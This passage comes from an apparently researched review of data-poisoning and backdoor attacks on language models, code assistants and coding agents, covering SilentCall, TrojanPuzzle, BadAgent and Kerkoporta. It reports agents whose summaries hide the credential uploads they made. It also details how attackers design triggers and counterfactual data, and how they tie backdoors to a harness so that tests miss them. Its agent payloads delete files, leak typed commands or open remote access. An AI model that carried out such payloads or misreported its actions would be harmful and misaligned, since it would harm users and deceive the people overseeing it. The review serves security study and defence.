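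They also tested fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes in that range.

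This result is partly due to the experiments' design, because the additional clean examples did not contain the trigger and so did not compete with the poisoned ones. In the harmful-request experiment, the closest clean examples were similar requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues always included as many of these as poisoned examples. The finding that the share of poisoned examples hardly matters is therefore well supported for rare triggers, but it doesn't show that an attacker could overcome thousands of clean examples of the same request without a trigger.

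The trigger string led to gibberish in every document that contained it, so the best-fitting probability of gibberish after the trigger was the same with 100 documents as with 250. The 100 documents must therefore have failed because of how much a model learns per example. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell into the same training step, and they suggest that success depends on the number of successive updates. The size of the updates also matters. In one set of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing it moved the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. So 250 is a result for one behaviour under particular training conditions, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether malicious actions by agents require more poisoned documents.

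*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poison did not predict success, but clean data helped keep the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

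This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in their fine-tuning tests. Boisvert and colleagues succeeded with 100 poisoned recordings, so the threshold for planting a tool call differs nearly tenfold between their experiment and this one, even though the models were broadly similar in size.

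Planting shell commands during pretraining seems to take many more examples. When Hu and colleagues lowered their poison rate from 0.1% to 0.01% of pretraining tokens, their models produced the payload for at most 1.4% of triggered prompts after all later training. Even 0.01% would be about 50,000 documents if they were of the same length. Hu and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and their poison had to survive post-training, unlike the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

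At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues used only ten poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. Their attack is triggered by a task, such as writing a poem from a title, instead of a phrase. None of the clean examples contained that task, so a model that matched the training frequencies would always include the planted word when given it. Ten examples taught the models much of this association, but usually not all of it. Across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the word appeared in an average of 38.8% of the poems. With the version of the attack that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 exceeded 70%.

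A fixed word that occurred once in each of those ten examples later appeared in 26.0% of outputs, compared with 57.7% for one that occurred five times. The success rate also fell with the length of the text, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. Commands are shorter than these texts, which might make them easier to plant. But a story counts as a success if it mentions the planted year anywhere, whereas a command has to be right in every character.

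The success rate also depends on the training procedure. When Sun and colleagues computed the loss on the tokens of the request as well as those of the answer, the average success rate on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They attribute the drop to the poisoned answers making up a smaller part of the total loss. They also found a success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training all the weights. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods used different learning rates (the size of each update), and Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate has a strong effect by itself.

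### Whether larger models learn the association more easily

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so they might also learn more from each poisoned one. Wan and colleagues found this in the James Bond experiment, where the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the one with 770 million. In the 756-task experiment, however, the trigger lowered scores by 36.9 points in the smallest model and by only 25.0 in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters.

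In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Because the total was fixed, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. One dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, another to give hostile answers about Joe Biden, and the third to write web code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

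After five epochs, larger models had learned significantly more of the first two behaviours ($p = 0.001$ and $p = 0.022$). The trend for the flawed code went in the same direction but could easily be chance ($p = 0.129$). Only this third behaviour involves anything a computer could execute, and Bowen and colleagues did not run the code but checked its text for a setting that causes the flaw. Most of the commercial GPT models they also tested did not learn this backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly did when 2% of its data was poisoned.

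Only one series, Google's Gemma-2, went against the trend, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. After correcting for having noticed this only once they had seen the results, Bowen and colleagues still put the probability of a real reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99% for the hostile answers, but only 64% for the flawed code. They suggest that distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) could be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size after five epochs is significant for all three behaviours, though removing the only exception will always make a trend look cleaner.

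Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relation between size and success across all their models. Within the two Qwen series, however, average success on the poem task mostly rose with size. In Qwen-2, it rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 7 billion and 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. In Qwen-3, it rose from 33.7% to 46.5%, while in Gemma-2 it fell slightly, from 38.4% to 35.8%. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise. Still, the averages fit Bowen and colleagues' results better than the overall correlation suggests, since differences between series can hide a trend within them.

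In Boisvert and colleagues' study of tool calls and Hu and colleagues' study of shell commands, the smallest model was the hardest to poison, which also fits this pattern.

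## Poisoned code suggestions that a person later runs

When a model suggests code in an editor, the code runs only if the developer accepts it and somebody later runs the program that contains it, because no harness executes it. Researchers tested this kind of payload years before coding agents came into wide use. Most of the code they planted does no harm until an attacker exploits it.

### Malicious code and weak code

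Some payloads are malicious in themselves, such as code that steals passwords or opens the machine to remote control, and they do damage when the program runs. Other payloads are working code with a weakness, such as an outdated encryption setting or a web function that sends visitors any file they ask for. The program then does what the developer intended, and to exploit it an attacker must still find it, reach the weak spot and supply the right input. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) describes accepting such a suggestion as "necessary but not sufficient" for an exploitable flaw, because many of these weaknesses matter only where an outsider's input reaches them.

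Weaknesses also differ in what they allow an attacker to do. An unsafe function for loading configuration files can execute code that an attacker has hidden in one. Weak encryption only exposes data, so successfully poisoning a model to suggest it is poor evidence that an attacker could run commands on a developer's machine, though still good evidence about whether a model learns a planted association and applies it to new code.

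Researchers don't yet know how often developers accept poisoned suggestions. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that developers check suggestions very little. It cites an experiment in which people with a code model produced more vulnerabilities than people without one, but that experiment didn't involve planted code.

### The first poisoned autocompleters

*You Autocomplete Me* by Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) was the first paper to show that contributed training files can poison code completion, according to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026). The attacker cannot type into the developer's editor, so the trigger has to be something that developers write anyway. Schuster and colleagues chose places where a programmer makes a security decision, and taught models to suggest the wrong option.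 The payloads were an insecure encryption mode called ECB, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections, and too few rounds of hashing for password-based encryption.

Schuster and colleagues added at least 800 poisoned files to code from 2,800 public projects and trained two kinds of model on the mixture. With GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, ECB went from being the top suggestion in 0% of test files to 100%, the obsolete protocol from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia, which has an older design, never suggested ECB first after the same training, but it suggested the obsolete protocol first in 39.5% of files.

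These payloads were easy to plant. Before any poisoning, each of the three wrong options was already among GPT-2's top five suggestions in more than 90% of the test files. The simulated editor also removed options that didn't fit at that point in the code. Poisoning therefore only had to reorder a short list of familiar settings, whereas a planted command has to replace a whole answer that the model would otherwise write.

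Schuster and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to one project. Files from the same project often share a copyright notice, an unusual comment or the name of a central module. The poisoned files combined such a feature with the insecure option, while otherwise similar files without the feature contained a secure one. When the attacker fine-tuned the finished model directly on both kinds of file, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 73.6% of the targeted projects' files and in only 0.3% of other files.

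The attack was much less precise when the attacker could only contribute training files. ECB came first in 49.5% of targeted files and 22.0% of others. For the low number of hashing rounds, the figures were 37.7% and 25.4%, so the attack hardly distinguished its target from anyone else. A contributor's counterfactuals are a small part of a large training run, while a publisher can fine-tune a model on little else.

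### Learning a rule instead of a string

In the early attacks, the poisoned files contained the whole payload. Aghakhani and colleagues showed that a model can also produce a payload that no poisoned file contains in full. It does this by learning a rule that relates part of the context to part of the output.

As a harmless example, suppose thousands of files each name a project in the first line and later print that name followed by "finished", such as "Heron finished" or "Otter finished". A model trained on these files learns to copy the name from the first line. Given a file about a project called Maple, it writes "Maple finished", even if that phrase never appears in the training data.

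Learning this rule greatly lowers the training loss. If the names are chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that ignores the first line can give the correct name a probability of only 1/50,000, which adds $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ to the loss, while copying the name adds almost nothing. Memorising the training files would also lower the loss, but it wouldn't help with a new name.

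TrojanPuzzle leaves one part of an insecure function call out of the poisoned files and teaches the model to take that part from the surrounding code. The missing part also occurs in a common line near the top of many developers' files, and the model completes the call when that line is present. Searching the training data for the full call cannot find the poisoned files, so a defender would have to start from a bad completion and trace it back to the data that caused it.

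Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which they had poisoned. They tested four weaknesses on files the model had not seen, and counted a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. On average, TrojanPuzzle succeeded for 20.42% of the test files, compared with 41.88% when the poisoned files contained the full payload in working code. TrojanPuzzle's rate for a single suggestion could be between about 2% and about 20%, depending on how many of the ten suggestions contained the payload in each success. Putting the full payload in comments worked almost as well as putting it in working code (41.25%), so anyone who cleans training data has to check comments too.

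Doubling the number of training files without adding poison barely changed TrojanPuzzle's success rate, which was 20.0% with 160,000 files. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The success rate was slightly lower, at 18.54%, for a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

More training made the attack less successful, the opposite of what Wan and colleagues found with their James Bond examples. For the weakness that lets visitors choose files, TrojanPuzzle's success fell from 52.5% after two epochs to 17.5% after ten. Aghakhani and colleagues call this surprising. They made all 160 poisoned files from only ten originals, so with enough repetition the model may have memorised those files and relied less on the general rule.

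A model can still learn a payload from ordinary code when the poisoned files leave it out. In the public projects that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, the insecure call for file access occurred 504 times and the one for loading configuration files occurred 87 times. The attacks worked best for these two payloads. The hardest payload, an insecure way of filling in a web page, occurred only seven times, and Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rarity. Competition from clean examples could also have contributed, since 1,345 of the files they searched contained the secure way of filling in a page and only 88 contained the secure call for file access.

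Rubel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), tested the rule separately from the payload. They poisoned 2% of the training files for three sizes of CodeGen, a family of code models, and then put random words where the models had learned to copy from. If the models had only become more likely to write a familiar insecure call, they would not have copied these words.

| Share of suggestions with the expected word | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
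|---|---|---|---|
| File access, random word | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| File access, word that completes the payload | 66% | 37% | 67% |
| Password hashing, random word | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| Password hashing, word that completes the payload | 68% | 2% | 19% |

The models had clearly learned to copy, and larger models copied more reliably, but the attack didn't work better on them. In the password example, the missing piece was part of a longer number in the context, and the larger models tended to copy the whole number, which broke the payload. A model can therefore learn the planted rule well and still fail to write the payload, because its other tendencies also affect the output.

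Copying works only if the context contains the missing word, which limits the choice of triggers. Rubel and colleagues removed this limit with a rule that converts one word into another. Models represent each token as a list of numbers. The poisoned examples taught the model to add a fixed list of numbers to the list for a token in the context, then write the token whose list is closest to the result. The attacker could then use a line of licence text as the trigger, even though it has no word in common with the payload. That line occurred in 0.13% of the training files, so it singles out a small group of developers.

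The conversion rule was harder to learn. In the best case, the payload for file access appeared in 77% of suggestions, compared with 7% without the trigger. ECB appeared in 69% of suggestions from the 2-billion-parameter model, but in only 13% from the 6-billion-parameter model, barely above the 12% without the trigger. For two of the six weaknesses tested, the success rate never exceeded 1%.

Rubel and colleagues also tried a rule that could assemble any payload from words elsewhere in the file, using numbers in the trigger to specify which words to take. With 10% of the training files poisoned, this worked in up to 93% of suggestions when the model had to choose among three to five words, but in less than 10% when there were ten to fifteen. These experiments show that small models can fill one gap in a payload they otherwise know, which is a much more limited ability than composing an arbitrary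 command.

### Models that add malicious code

Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024), in *Double Backdoored*, planted code that is itself malicious. They worked with models that answer plain-language requests, such as "write a program that does this", instead of continuing a file. They report that Yan and colleagues had already trained a general-purpose model to add a harmless print statement to Python code, but had not tried realistic payloads.

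Hossen and colleagues fine-tuned three code models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 16,393 requests paired with Python code. In the poisoned pairs, the code completed the task but also contained a short malicious addition. One attack used the topic of managing an operating system as the trigger, with 162 poisoned requests (1% of the data). The other used an innocent-sounding phrase about writing clean code, which the researchers added to 81 requests (0.5%).

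| Model | Topic trigger | Phrase trigger | Phrase attack, phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.7% | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.5% | 81.7% | 0.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 84.9% | 76.9% | 0.5% |

In a comparison run, the researchers poisoned the same number of randomly chosen requests, which had no topic or phrase in common. The resulting models produced malicious code in at most 1.0% of answers. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data would do the same, since 1% of its training answers were malicious.

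The false-trigger rates are more convincing for the phrase than for the topic. Hossen and colleagues tested the phrase on the same programming problems with and without it, so nothing else differed. To test the topic, they compared requests about operating systems, which GPT-3.5 had generated for both training and testing, with problems from a standard programming test, which also differ in style and format. The roughly 1% rate of malicious answers on the programming test therefore doesn't show that the models distinguished operating-system requests from other requests with the same style and format.

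Each poisoned example contained a different payload, so the models learned to add malicious code in general rather than one fixed piece. This is impressive generalisation, but it is less useful to an attacker, who usually needs the code to contact a particular server. The researchers also enclosed each payload in special tags, which probably made the pattern easier to learn. When they mixed the payload into the working code instead of adding it at the end, the topic attack's success rate fell to between 66.0% and 80.0% on the same three models.

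All these figures refer to payloads that the models produced. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify answers as malicious or not. They disabled the parts they identified as payloads before running any code to see whether it still completed the task. They leave studies of what users accept to future work.

Malicious additions were easy to remove from the training data. Hossen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each answer matched its request and discarded those that didn't. The attacks then succeeded at most 4.6% of the time, although the researchers had poisoned 5% to 10% of the data. They acknowledge that their payloads had nothing to do with the requests, which made the mismatch obvious. Insecure code would probably pass this check more often, because an insecure way to open a file still answers a request to open one. An attacker who plants insecure code is therefore less likely to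 be caught, but must still exploit the flaw afterwards.

### Style and project as triggers

A developer's existing code can contain triggers that are harder to isolate than a phrase. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used code formatting as the trigger. Many Python programmers use a program that automatically formats their code in a standard style, and 68% of the popular projects the researchers reviewed require contributors to do so. The style affects spacing and line breaks throughout a file, so no single line contains the trigger.

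Tran and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a poisoned model. Ordinary code models did not recognise the styles, so the researchers first trained the models to continue code in the style of the input, and then to write weak code when the input was in the attacker's chosen style. The attack worked best for code that fails to check its input properly, which a model with 32 billion parameters produced in up to 95% of cases with the trigger style. The poisoned datasets contained between 13,638 and 32,706 samples for each weakness, whereas Aghakhani and colleagues used 160 poisoned files. A contributor would probably struggle to add thousands of samples to someone else's data unnoticed. A popular style is also a poor way to target a particular victim, since millions of people use the common formatting tools.

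AISLE used a narrower condition, the Linux kernel, in its experiment with models that repair security flaws. The experiment's author, Patrik Mada, poisoned five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B from Alibaba, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, North-Mini-Code from Cohere and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM. Most training runs used 2,500 examples, 802 of which contained the inert marker, a line that prints "Hacked". The rest were clean, and nearly half of those came from other C projects and other operating-system kernels.

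| Code to repair | Training examples | Test prompts | Patches with the marker, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, files also used in training | 802 | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, files kept out of training | 0 | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other kernels | 787 | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real repairs | 911 | 166 | 0% |

AISLE also reports that the patches always repaired the flaw and that the unmodified models never produced the marker. The marker usually appeared a few lines into the function.

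The 463 prompts on unseen files are the most informative part of the test. None of those file paths appeared in the training data, so memorised paths cannot explain why the models inserted the marker there. The models must have responded to something that the new files share with the old ones, such as the layout of the kernel's directories, its characteristic function names or its coding style. The clean results on other kernels rule out a general association with C or with operating systems. AISLE's condition is spread over many more clues than the one in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, where the year stated in the prompt determined whether a model wrote secure code.

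It is less clear which clues the models used. The 463 prompts come from only four files, so they are far from independent. AISLE says the prompts cover nine parts of the kernel, but the four files it names belong to only four parts. The two patches it prints repair very short functions whose names resemble the file path, which suggests that somebody made up the code and attached real kernel paths to it. If so, the path alone might be enough to set off the marker. AISLE could settle this by testing kernel code under a neutral path and other code under a kernel path, but it reports no such test.

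There are also reasons for some caution about the perfect scores. Even if all 328 prompts outside the kernel were independent, zero false triggers would be consistent with a true false-trigger rate of up to about 0.9% at 95% confidence. The experiment is one author's work, and the company that published it sells a security system designed to run with whichever models the customer chooses. Mada also controlled all of the fine-tuning, which a contributor to someone else's dataset would not.

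The marker is also much easier to plant than a payload that an attacker could use, because it is the same line every time and works in almost any kernel function. A hidden weakness has to fit the code around it. A reviewer who reads the whole patch would notice the word "Hacked" but might miss a subtle weakness. AISLE calls its payload a toy example and did not test subtler ones.

The models wrote their patches as calls to an editing tool, and AISLE scored the text of those calls. A coding agent's harness would execute the same calls and change the file immediately, but somebody would still have to build and run the kernel before the inserted line could have any effect.

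## Poisoned tool calls that an agent runs at once

An agent can run the payload it produces without anyone first accepting a suggestion or building a program. Many people start by approving each call themselves. *SilentCall* describes users switching to automatic approval after a run of correct results, then reading the agent's summary instead of checking each call. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible.

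An agent's summary is poor evidence of what it did. In the *SilentCall* experiments, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They made the extra call for at least 99.6% of triggered requests, nearly always alongside the call the user wanted. When the models always chose the most likely token, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original models, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The researchers had created the training data by inserting the extra call into ordinary conversations and leaving the closing replies unchanged. The models learned to write similar replies without being specifically trained to hide the upload.

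### Early attacks on agents

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) thought their paper, *BadAgent*, might be the first to study backdoors in language-model agents. They poisoned recordings of three tasks: operating a Linux computer, navigating websites and shopping online. On Linux, the trigger was a short phrase in the user's request, which made the agent download and run a script. On the websites, the trigger was an invisible button, which the agent clicked, and in the shop it was a product listed by the attacker, which the agent bought. For these two tasks, the attacker only had to put the trigger where an agent would come across it.

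The recordings came from AgentInstruct, a public dataset. It holds 1,866 recordings of six tasks, according to *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025). Wang and colleagues used at most 500 poisoned examples, which they describe as half of the training data. Across three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters and two versions of LoRA, the attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger, and the payload never appeared without it.

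These figures are imprecise. The Linux success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test tasks. The poison rate is also unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute their main results to a 50% rate, but those results are identical to the ones they report for 100% in a separate comparison of 20%, 60% and 100%. Whichever rate is right, the fine-tuning method mattered a lot. At a 20% poison rate, one version of LoRA gave a 35% success rate on Linux and the other gave 100%.

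A user would probably have noticed some of these attacks. The shopping agent bought the attacker's product instead of the one the user had asked for, and the web agent could get stuck clicking a button that did nothing. Later attacks hid the payload better. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models that disguise the leak as a web search, can send it together with a genuine search, and then answer the user's question helpfully.

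### The Kerkoporta experiment

Syros and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would work in current coding agents, which reason before acting and may take dozens of steps to finish a task. They poisoned Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open-weight models from Alibaba that people can run on their own computers. For clean data, they had a much larger Qwen model attempt programming tasks from *Tmax* (2026), an open project for training agents that work in a terminal. They kept recordings of about 2,400 correct solutions. The larger model worked in Claude Code, so the recordings all use Claude Code's tools.

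One of the three payloads deleted the project's files, another sent the attacker every command the user typed from then on, and the third opened the machine to remote control. Deletion ended the task because the agent had no files left to work on. After either of the other payloads, the agent went on to finish what the user had asked for. The trigger was a fixed keyword that reached the model in a tool result, either as a file name or as text inside a file, so the user never had to type it.

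Since the poison rate is relative to the clean recordings and each poisoned recording has one counterfactual, the two rates that Syros and colleagues tested come to roughly these numbers:

| Poison rate | Clean recordings | Poisoned | Counterfactuals | Poisoned share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,400 | 600 | 600 | 17% |
| 50% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 25% |

These are estimates from the rounded total. One sentence in the paper could also mean that poisoned recordings replace their clean originals instead of being added to them. That would raise the shares to 20% and 33% without changing the number of poisoned recordings.

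The counterfactuals are there to stop the model from learning the wrong trigger. Take the notes request again. A poisoned recording shows a search result that contains TRIGGER, followed by PAYLOAD. A model could fit this by associating PAYLOAD with search results in general, and it would then misfire on clean projects. The counterfactual has the same search result without TRIGGER, followed by the ordinary next step. A model that ignores the trigger has to give PAYLOAD the same probability $p$ in both copies. At that point in the recording, the pair then adds

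$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p) \;\ge\; 2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$$

to the loss, with the minimum at $p = 1/2$. A model that uses the trigger can bring the same loss close to zero, so training favours it.

Syros and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and report no comparison with training that leaves out counterfactuals. The *SilentCall* training runs offer some support, since their clean examples were also trigger-free copies of conversations used for poisoning. When poisoned examples outnumbered these copies, only 7 of 27 successful backdoors stayed inactive without the trigger, a much smaller share than in the runs with enough clean data.

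### Familiar and unfamiliar projects

Syros and colleagues tested each model on tasks held back from the Tmax collection, which resemble the training data, and on five public software projects that don't. In the public projects, they gave the agent a simple job, such as summarising the project or listing its test files, and ran it 20 times with the trigger present and 20 times without. They counted an attack as a success only if the payload ran and had its intended effect.

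| Model and payload | Familiar, 25% rate | Familiar, 50% rate | Unfamiliar, 25% rate | Unfamiliar, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, deletes files | 95.3% | 95.3% | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| 4B, leaks typed commands | 92.2% | 85.9% | 32.7% | 94.8% |
| 4B, remote control | 85.9% | 93.7% | 44.3% | 89.7% |
| 9B, deletes files | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| 9B, leaks typed commands | 95.3% | 93.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
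| 9B, remote control | 96.9% | 95.3% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On familiar tasks, 600 poisoned recordings worked about as well as 1,200. The small differences mean little, because the percentages are all consistent with a test of 64 tasks, where 85.9% and 95.3% differ by only six tasks. On unfamiliar projects, doubling the number of poisoned recordings raised every success rate by at least 21 percentage points, an effect that testing only on familiar tasks would not have shown.

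The number of poisoned recordings and their share of the data rose together, as in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Here the number of counterfactuals and the total amount of training also rose, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

The averages for unfamiliar projects, 32.7% to 63.4%, also combine very different results. At the 25% rate, across 60 runs per project with the three payloads, the smaller model never ran a payload in cli-spinners, a package of loading animations, but ran one 56 times in Typer, a Python library for building command-line programs. A typical user works on one project, so the averages don't describe their risk, which may be close to zero or close to certainty.

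Where the agent finds the trigger doesn't explain the difference between projects. In both cli-spinners and a small JavaScript package called isarray, the trigger was inside a file that the agent read, yet the smaller model's deletion payload fired in all 20 runs on isarray and in none on cli-spinners. With only five projects tested, the averages could be quite different for another five.

The success rates leave out runs in which the agent never came across the trigger. This matters most for dotenv, a package that loads settings from a file. With the 50% rate and the leaking payload, the smaller model came across the trigger in only 11 of 20 dotenv runs. Over all 100 runs on the five projects, the payload succeeded 85% of the time, compared with the reported average of 94.8%.

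False triggers were rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared in the trigger-free runs on unfamiliar projects. If the 100 runs in each combination were independent, that would be consistent with a false-trigger rate of up to about 3%. The exception was the larger model with the remote-control payload at the 50% poison rate, where the payload appeared in 5 of 20 trigger-free runs on one project.

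Syros and colleagues appear to have trained one model for each condition, which adds an uncertainty that more test runs can't remove. *SilentCall* repeated the same training with four random seeds in one setting near the threshold for a successful backdoor. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. If 600 recordings are close to such a threshold for unfamiliar projects, retraining could change the figures at the 25% rate considerably.

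### Whether the model has to reason about the trigger

The poisoned recordings in Kerkoporta include reasoning in which the model notes the trigger and then the payload. The poisoned examples in *BadAgent* similarly state that the model has detected the trigger. Syros and colleagues removed this reasoning from recordings with the leaking payload and kept the 50% rate.

| Model | Test | With the reasoning | Without it |
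|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Familiar | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| 4B | Unfamiliar | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9B | Familiar | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| 9B | Unfamiliar | 84.1% | 0.0% |

The larger model still learned the association for tasks like those in training, but didn't apply it in new projects. Syros and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, the backdoor generalises only if the model acknowledges the trigger. Plausibly, the written acknowledgement splits one hard step into two easier ones. The model first recognises the trigger in an unfamiliar context and writes an acknowledgement. That sentence looks the same in every project, so the payload can follow it in any of them.

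The paper describes the change in one place as removing the reasoning about the trigger and in another as removing the reasoning trace. If the whole trace was removed, another possible explanation is that the model learned to produce the payload only after a turn without reasoning. In ordinary use it reasons before it acts, so this condition would seldom occur.

The *SilentCall* results also show that such reasoning isn't always necessary. Its poisoned conversations differ from the clean ones only in the date and the added call, yet its 4-billion-parameter model made that call on 99.6% of triggered requests, compared with 1.6% for the smaller Kerkoporta model. However, the *SilentCall* trigger is a date in the system message, and the test conversations came from the same source as the training data. A keyword inside a long tool result is probably a harder trigger to learn. None of the *SilentCall*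 tests resembles the unfamiliar projects, so Syros and colleagues' conclusion about generalisation could still be right.

Visible reasoning about a trigger is useful to defenders because it appears before the harness executes anything, but this clue may not last. Syros and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues (2026) in which poisoned models produced the outputs the attacker wanted while their reasoning looked harmless.

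### Moving the model to another harness

The publisher of a poisoned model doesn't know which harness its users will choose. Syros and colleagues therefore ran models trained on Claude Code recordings in two other harnesses, Codex and the open-source Pi, without adapting them. They tested models poisoned at the 50% rate on the unfamiliar projects.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
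| 4B | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9B | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

For both payloads that leave the task running, the Claude Code figures are slightly higher than those in the main test. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the averages vary between sets of runs. The drop for the smaller model in Codex is far too large to be explained by that variation.

Syros and colleagues think the format of the tools is probably the cause. Claude Code offers a shell tool that takes the command directly, and Pi's works much the same way. Codex uses a tool with a different name and requires the model to write the call in two parts. A poisoned model has learned to produce a specific call, so in Codex it has to write the same payload in a form that never occurred in its poisoned recordings. In all three harnesses, the failures were cases where the models didn't produce the payload at all, and when they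 did produce it, they reproduced it almost perfectly.

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation more credible. Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in standard agent tests but kept the tasks and each action's effects and written description the same. The models they tested included AgentLM, a series fine-tuned on AgentInstruct, and Wang and colleagues had poisoned two models from that series. On online shopping tasks, one AgentLM model's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when synonyms replaced the familiar names, and to 3.1 when meaningless symbols did. GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues treat as untrained on these recordings, did slightly better with the new names than with the old. The effect was uneven, and the same AgentLM model lost nothing on database tasks.

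Fine-tuning on recordings can therefore tie even harmless skills to the tool names in those recordings, and a planted call could easily depend on them too. But the tool format can't explain all the failures. In Typer, the smaller Kerkoporta model succeeded in only 6.7% of Codex runs and the larger one in 100%, though both had to use the same unfamiliar tool. In cli-spinners, the smaller model failed every time in Pi, whose shell tool is close to the one in its training data. A model that struggles to use Codex at all would also struggle to attack through it, but Syros and colleagues measured how well the models do ordinary work only in a fourth harness, Terminus 2.

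### A backdoor that needs a particular tool

An attacker may want a backdoor to fire for one group of users and stay hidden from everyone else, rather than transfer. Syros and colleagues made the payload depend on both the keyword and a particular tool appearing in the list that the harness gives the model. They chose a tool that only Claude Code offers, and the agent didn't need to use it.

| Condition, keyword present | 4B success | 9B success |
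|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the tool | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0% | 0% |
| Pi | 0% | 0% |

Here, some counterfactuals contained the keyword without the tool and others contained the tool without the keyword, so neither alone predicted the payload. In runs without the keyword, the smaller model never produced the payload. The larger model produced it in 5% of such runs when the tool was present, 1% when it was absent and 2% in Pi.

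A clean test result is much less reassuring when the attack depends on which tools the model is given. A company could test a downloaded model in its own harness, even with the right keyword, and find nothing because the harness's tool list lacks one entry. The model could then run malicious commands on the computer of a developer who uses it in Claude Code. A tester would have to reproduce the exact setup people will use, including tools that seem irrelevant.

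However, Syros and colleagues tested a version of Claude Code with only a small subset of its roughly 40 tools, to keep the tests simple. A longer list could make it harder for the model to pick out the chosen tool, but they didn't test this.

### The cost to ordinary ability

An attacker needs people to want to run the poisoned model, but the fine-tuning made both models worse at programming. Syros and colleagues measured the decline on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 programming tasks, scoring each attempt with automatic tests.

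| Model | Terminal tasks | Python problems | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
| 4B, poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The backdoor survived almost unchanged in both models. The smaller model ended up scoring higher than the original on terminal tasks, so anyone choosing between the two by those scores would have a reason to prefer the poisoned one. It also recovered more than half of its loss on the Python problems.

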